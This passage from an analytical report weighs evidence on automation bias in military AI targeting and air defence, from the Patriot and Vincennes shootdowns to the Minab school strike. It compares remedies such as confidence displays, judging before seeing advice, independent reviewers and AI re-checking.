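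Talbert describes a training exercise in which the opposing team used AI to monitor hotel cameras. A man left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head lowered, and the software gave that camera's feed a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he was outside, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven gait. The team could correct the miss because it still had the recording.

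The argument fits some of the wartime cases better than others. Talbert cites Lavender, where officers reportedly received names for approval with little time to consider anything else. At Minab, the correct description of the site existed in another tool, but it did not reach commanders because the databases were not connected, not because an AI had ranked it too low. If CNN's sources are right, commanders also saw warnings that the intelligence was old, so they could see that it might be wrong. For the Chinese ship, the report apparently offered one explanation of the cargo, and officials found the alternatives when they opened the underlying intelligence.

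Talbert treats the Patriot shootdowns as cases of automation bias and writes that crews trusted the computer "over contradicting human observations". The investigations do not support this for the Tornado. The crew that shot it down had a symbol and its data, but no sighting that contradicted them. Their situation was closer to the triage trap, because the battery lacked the wider air picture that might have suggested the aircraft was friendly.

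Human staffs also filter what they send to commanders, who could not consider every building in a country. Talbert accepts that the pressures are old but argues that AI intensifies them. This is plausible, but nobody has compared how often people and software leave good options off the lists they prepare. The comparison would be possible in an exercise, where the organisers know every option in advance. In a real war, there is usually no record that an option was missed.

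### Anonymous sources and missing counts

Readers cannot check the positions or motives of the sources for these accounts, though the sources may be honest and well informed. An official who worked on the target list has a reason to blame software, someone who opposed the staff cuts has a reason to stress them, and Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data. Abraham's six officers described practices that some of them had taken part in, which makes their account more credible, but six people cannot show how consistently a large army followed those practices.

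Dozens of outlets have reported the main claims about Minab, but most rely on Bloomberg, CNN or a few other news organisations, so the repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Decoder credits the story of the analyst's note to the Los Angeles Times but also mentions a reply that the responsible agency gave to Bloomberg, so two apparent confirmations may come from the same reporting. Bloomberg and CNN may also have spoken to some of the same people.

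All the cases became public because something went wrong or almost did. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrong strikes, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 13. The public record of Minab is consistent with either rate, since reporters are much more likely to learn of a destroyed school than of a bomb on an empty warehouse. There is also no count of the bad recommendations that officers rejected, so nobody can tell whether human review at Central Command usually worked but failed at Minab, or hardly ever changed a decision.

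There is no good comparison with targeting by people alone either. Shabibi examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased after its introduction. But the US military has not revealed which strikes Maven assisted, and the increase could have come from more strikes or looser rules. Human analysts working without AI have made the same kind of mistake as the one at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

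A fair comparison must consider the number of strikes as well as the share that were wrong. Suppose people working without AI choose 200 targets a day and get 2 per cent wrong, while people using AI choose 1,000 and get 1 per cent wrong. The AI halves the error rate, but the number of wrong strikes rises from four a day to ten. These figures are invented because no armed force has published the real ones. Lewis recommends assessing the effects of operations that use AI, since otherwise the military cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

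## Tests of oversight: which designs reduced errors

Armed forces changed their rules, equipment or training after most of these mistaken attacks, but they seldom measured whether the changes worked. A fair test compares people who have a remedy with similar people who do not. The most important outcome to measure is harm, such as the loss of a friendly aircraft, but it is so rare that researchers usually count errors in a simulator or laboratory instead. Some studies only ask users what they think of a new design, which is weaker evidence because an operator who never learns the right answer can be content with a misleading tool.

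### Limits on automatic fire

After the Tornado shootdown, the first new firing rule was to keep Patriot launchers on standby. It failed within ten days, when the F/A-18 was lost. Commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF codes, which were more reliable, according to a Trench Art article on the Patriot's conflict with fighter pilots.

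When automatic mode is banned, a wrong label or a badly worded order cannot launch a missile unless someone also decides to fire. The ban does not stop a crew that believes a wrong label, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

No US Patriot unit is known to have shot down another friendly aircraft since 2 April 2003. How strongly this suggests that the ban worked depends on how many chances there were for another mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or about 19,000 up to 2 April and 22,000 afterwards if the daily number was constant. At the earlier rate, Patriot units would have shot down an average of 2.3 more aircraft in the second period. Even if the risk had not changed, there was about a 10 per cent chance that they would shoot down none.

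This calculation is biased in favor of the ban, because the first period ends with an accident by definition. Leaving that accident out of the earlier rate raises the chance of a second period without accidents to about one in three. Baghdad also fell on 9 April, after which crews had less reason to expect missiles.

The years since then add less evidence than they seem to. Aircraft have flown past Patriot batteries many times, but a crew that expects no attack and has no permission to fire is unlikely to shoot at them. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024. Even if the reports are true, the 2003 order was given to American crews and did not apply to that battery or to the Kuwaiti forces that shot down three American jets in 2026.

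During the invasion, several pilots had to manoeuvre, release decoys or call a radar aircraft for help because a Patriot radar had locked on to them. Counting these near misses before and after each new rule could have shown a change much sooner than counting lost aircraft, but no such count is public.

Banning Patriot's automatic mode slows the response when missiles arrive together. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but it also expected Patriot to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars. In such an attack, the ban could protect friendly aircraft but let a missile through. No published test has measured how many missiles would get through.

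### Better identification signals

More reliable IFF gives crews better evidence without slowing them down. The British board believed that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado. But telling pilots to use unencrypted codes helps only if the batteries have loaded those codes, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not. Unencrypted replies are also easier for an enemy to imitate.

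The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair the encrypted Mode 4 system and to add protection that did not depend on it, such as safe return corridors for aircraft. About a decade after the shootdowns, DOT&E reported that the Army was still fielding equipment for Mode 5, Mode 4's replacement, for Patriot. The *Gettysburg* had Mode 5 in 2024, but faults kept some Mode 5 replies from the crew. There is no published before-and-after count of wrong engagements for either system.

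### Redesigned displays on Navy ships

A month after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, Defense Secretary Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays on its Aegis cruisers and give their operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No public data show whether either measure reduced errors at sea.

The Navy also began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to two opposite mistakes. In 1987 the captain of the frigate *Stark* did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later the captain of the *Vincennes* fired on an airliner. A display that merely made crews more reluctant to shoot would have made mistakes like the *Vincennes*'s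 less likely but mistakes like the *Stark*'s more likely.

Researchers first watched experienced officers use ordinary displays in a simulator. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track regardless of new information. These errors closely resemble those investigators suspected on the *Vincennes*, although the officers in the simulator were in no danger.

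The researchers then built a prototype that left the decisions to people and presented the ship's existing data more clearly. A graph showed how a track's height and distance had changed, which matters because a single reading is often ambiguous. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many fly in between. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. A later version added an arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

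Eight expert teams tested the prototype, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons. Every team ran four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order between teams.

| Outcome | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Important tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
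| Important tracks identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings issued and tracks illuminated by radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Share of messages about important tracks | No significant difference |
| Officers' rating of its usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

These results are good evidence that the prototype helped crews notice threats and respond to them, which should reduce misses. They provide much less evidence about false alarms, because Morrison and colleagues give no count of wrong engagements. They report that officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but these ratings are opinions. In signal detection terms, crews may take more defensive actions because they distinguish threats better or because they have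 lowered their threshold, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large difference in wrong engagements. Even if crews had fired on no harmless aircraft in the 16 runs with the prototype, they would have had to do so in at least five of the other 16 for a standard statistical test to find a significant difference. Some of the positive results are also uncertain. The reduction in sensor messages was only just significant, and the statistical test apparently treated two comparisons from the same team as independent.

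The teams used an earlier version of the prototype than the one the paper describes in detail. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so it is unclear which one helped.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes the plan for a final TADMUS experiment that would combine the displays with training, but it gives no results. Eight six-person teams would use ordinary displays, and another eight would receive the prototype display and extra training. The full set of TADMUS courses took about 12½ hours, so the researchers selected about five and a half hours of material. They also had trouble getting scorers to agree. Comparing the two groups would not have separated the effect of the display from that of the training, although five pilot teams had used the display without the training.

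### Training Patriot crews

The Army's investigators had criticised rote drills, and Hawley and colleagues proposed replacing them with practice in realistic scenarios. Crews would first become competent in routine operations and then face situations in which the automation was wrong. The training would have clear performance standards, qualified instructors and detailed feedback after each exercise. Hawley and colleagues doubted that the Army would find the time, keep soldiers in their jobs long enough to become experts or motivate them to do so.

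The Army soon had a chance to test some of its changes to Patriot, including new software to correct the faults found in 2003 and a new coordination centre at the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. If the centre worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. More people with a wider view of the airspace might notice a wrong label, but the Army first had to show that they could do so in the seconds available.

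Preparations for the test ran from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley, whose team observed them, writes that the soldiers completed their training events but did not meet the performance goals. During the test, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them, such as wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections, were "still all-too-frequent".

The crews' simulated attacks on friendly aircraft measure error more directly than anything in the TADMUS results. But Hawley doesn't count them or compare these crews with crews using the old software, so the changes could have helped a little, had no effect or made matters worse. The crews were also too poorly prepared for a fair test of the new software and command post. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. According to Hawley, the request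 to release the software nevertheless reported few problems.

The Army's air defence school later demonstrated new training methods, which Hawley called "a tentative first step", but he reports no measured reduction in errors. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from a Pentagon information centre, says the Army still judged the readiness of Patriot units only by maintenance and the replacement of equipment. A unit could therefore count as ready even if its crews could not recognise a false track. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards for how well users must understand an automated system before they operate it, which would close this gap, but they report no test of such standards.

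A small laboratory experiment gives more direct support for letting people practise with a faulty aid. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced software failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but were still at risk of following wrong advice. The training mainly affected checking, which takes time that an operator in an air defence unit may not have.

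### Showing confidence, explaining and judging first

Interface designers have tried to reduce overtrust without retraining users. One approach is to display the system's confidence in each recommendation, so that users know when to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this on 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed.

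The pilots who saw the system's changing confidence level had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This evidence is unusually good because the participants were professionals and the outcome measured was a serious error. However, the benefit depends on the confidence display being accurate. The software that labelled the Tornado a missile was applying its criteria correctly, so showing the crew how well the track matched those criteria could have made them more certain of the wrong label.

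Explanations of an AI's recommendations have a weaker record. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies published since 2015 and concluded that explanations often made a system more acceptable to users but were not enough to make decisions more accurate. Very technical explanations and very simple ones could both increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found in experiments on reading and reasoning tasks that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

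A third approach makes users think before they can accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for its advice or ask for it. Taken together, these designs significantly reduced the acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a good reason not to choose an interface by user preference.

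Judging first could also work when reviewing fixed targets, if an analyst looked at recent images of a building and said what it was before seeing the database label. At 15 seconds per target, this would add about four hours of work to a list of 1,000, which a large staff could handle. It would be much harder to do in a Patriot engagement that allows ten seconds, and an operator who has seen only radar data may have no good basis for a first judgement.

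The West Point experiment cannot show whether judging first helps, because the cadets and the public both identified each aircraft before seeing the advice.

### Independent reviewers and civilian-harm staff

Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army operates Patriot with how the Navy operates Aegis. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews to react quickly. The Navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying each track, even when the system could do it alone. Both services shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down another friendly aircraft a month after the study appeared. Neither approach prevents all such errors, and the comparison cannot establish which has the lower error rate because nobody has published how many tracks each service's crews handled under similar conditions.

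Adding people helps only if they bring different information, as did the officials who checked the intelligence behind the false report about the Chinese ship. That case is a single success with no comparison group, so it cannot show how often such checks succeed.

There is equally little evidence that civilian-harm specialists reduce errors. No such specialist assessed the Minab school before the strike, but there is no public record of how often Central Command's team had caught or missed such mistakes before, so nobody can say how likely a review was to prevent the strike. Commanders could measure the effect of review by sending a random half of their planned fixed targets to a second team that had not seen the first team's conclusions, then counting the entries it corrected.

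### Changes after Minab and AI that checks AI

Central Command tightened its procedures after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws largely on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff use more public information about civilian activity, and the command has strengthened its rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

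These changes address the outdated record that led to the Minab strike, but no figures show that they have reduced errors. Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and nobody changes the database entry, the same mistake can recur on the next target list.

The value of an AI check depends on whether its errors are independent of the errors it is supposed to find. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 outdated entries. A checker that catches 80 per cent of them leaves four. But if half of the outdated entries pass the check because the checker relies on the same database, it catches only eight of the other ten and leaves 12 in total. A second program that uses a recent photograph of each site would be a better check than a more advanced one that rereads the old record.

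Errors are also correlated across different AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of more accurate models tended to be more strongly correlated, even when different companies had built them. The study did not cover military software, but it is a strong reason to measure shared errors before treating agreement between two programs as confirmation.

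An AI checker also produces false alarms. If the checker in the example wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 980 sound entries, staff will get 98 false alarms alongside 16 useful warnings. Reviewing all 114 at half an hour each would take 57 hours. Staff who lack that time may start dismissing warnings, as some commanders reportedly dismissed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

Central Command could test the new checks by hiding known mistakes in target lists used for practice. Some of these mistakes would need to differ from the one at Minab, because developers who know that case can easily build software that catches it. Because a correct warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it, the test should also record what officers do with each warning.

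### What policy requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, which seem to include Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes.

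The directive governs weapons, while software such as Maven recommends targets to people who then choose a weapon. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that legal debate has neglected such software because people assume it merely assists human decisions. They believe it can limit the human role in choosing targets even when an officer gives final approval.

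The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse this declaration, which is not legally binding, say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

Requiring training does not show that it reduces errors. Neither document sets a maximum rate at which trained operators may accept wrong advice, so a force could comply by running a course that changes nobody's decisions. The Patriot crews of 2006 completed their training events without reaching the standard.

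### The remedies compared

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Confirmation by a second kind of sensor comes first because American missile warning officers used it to reject false alarms in real operations. The experiments below it made fairer comparisons, but under artificial conditions. Most of the entries on delay and missed threats are judgements, since few of the studies measured either.

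| Remedy | Evidence that it reduces errors | Outcome measured | Cost in delay | Effect on missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by a different kind of sensor | Moderate: officers rejected real false alarms in 1979–80; no comparison group | False alarms rejected in operation | Seconds to minutes | More misses if only one sensor can see the threat |
| Changing confidence display | Moderate: simulator experiment on 30 pilots | Serious flying errors | Very little | Users may ignore a true warning marked as uncertain |
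| Thinking before accepting the advice | Moderate: experiment on 199 volunteers choosing food | Wrong advice accepted | Seconds per decision | Users may reject more correct warnings |
| TADMUS displays | Moderate for noticing threats, weak for preventing wrong shots | Simulator performance and opinion | None found; may save time | Probably fewer |
| Practice with a faulty aid | Weak: experiment on 24 people | Mainly how much they checked | Longer checks | Not known |
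| Military and AI education | Weak: cadets did better than the public, but without an untrained cadet group | Wrong advice accepted | None during use | Not known |
| More reliable IFF | Weak: accident findings only | Harm, without a before-and-after count | Almost none | Some if an enemy imitates a friendly reply |
| Ban on automatic fire | Weak: no known US Patriot shootdown since, but few real chances for one | Harm | Seconds per engagement | Potentially many more in a mass missile attack |
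| Independent reviewers and civilian-harm staff | Weak: single cases | Harm in those cases | Minutes to hours per target | Moving targets may escape |
| Explanations | Mixed: Israeli personnel approved more AI-based strikes; other participants accepted more wrong advice | Approvals and errors | Reading time | Possibly fewer, because users reject less |
| New Patriot software, command post and training | Poor: mistaken attacks continued in the Army's test | Errors in a field test, without a published count | An extra step before firing | Not published |
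| AI re-checking and refresh rules after Minab | None published | None | Depends on the number of warnings | Valid targets may wait for review |
| Policy requirements alone | None | None | Depends on how forces comply | Depends on how forces comply |
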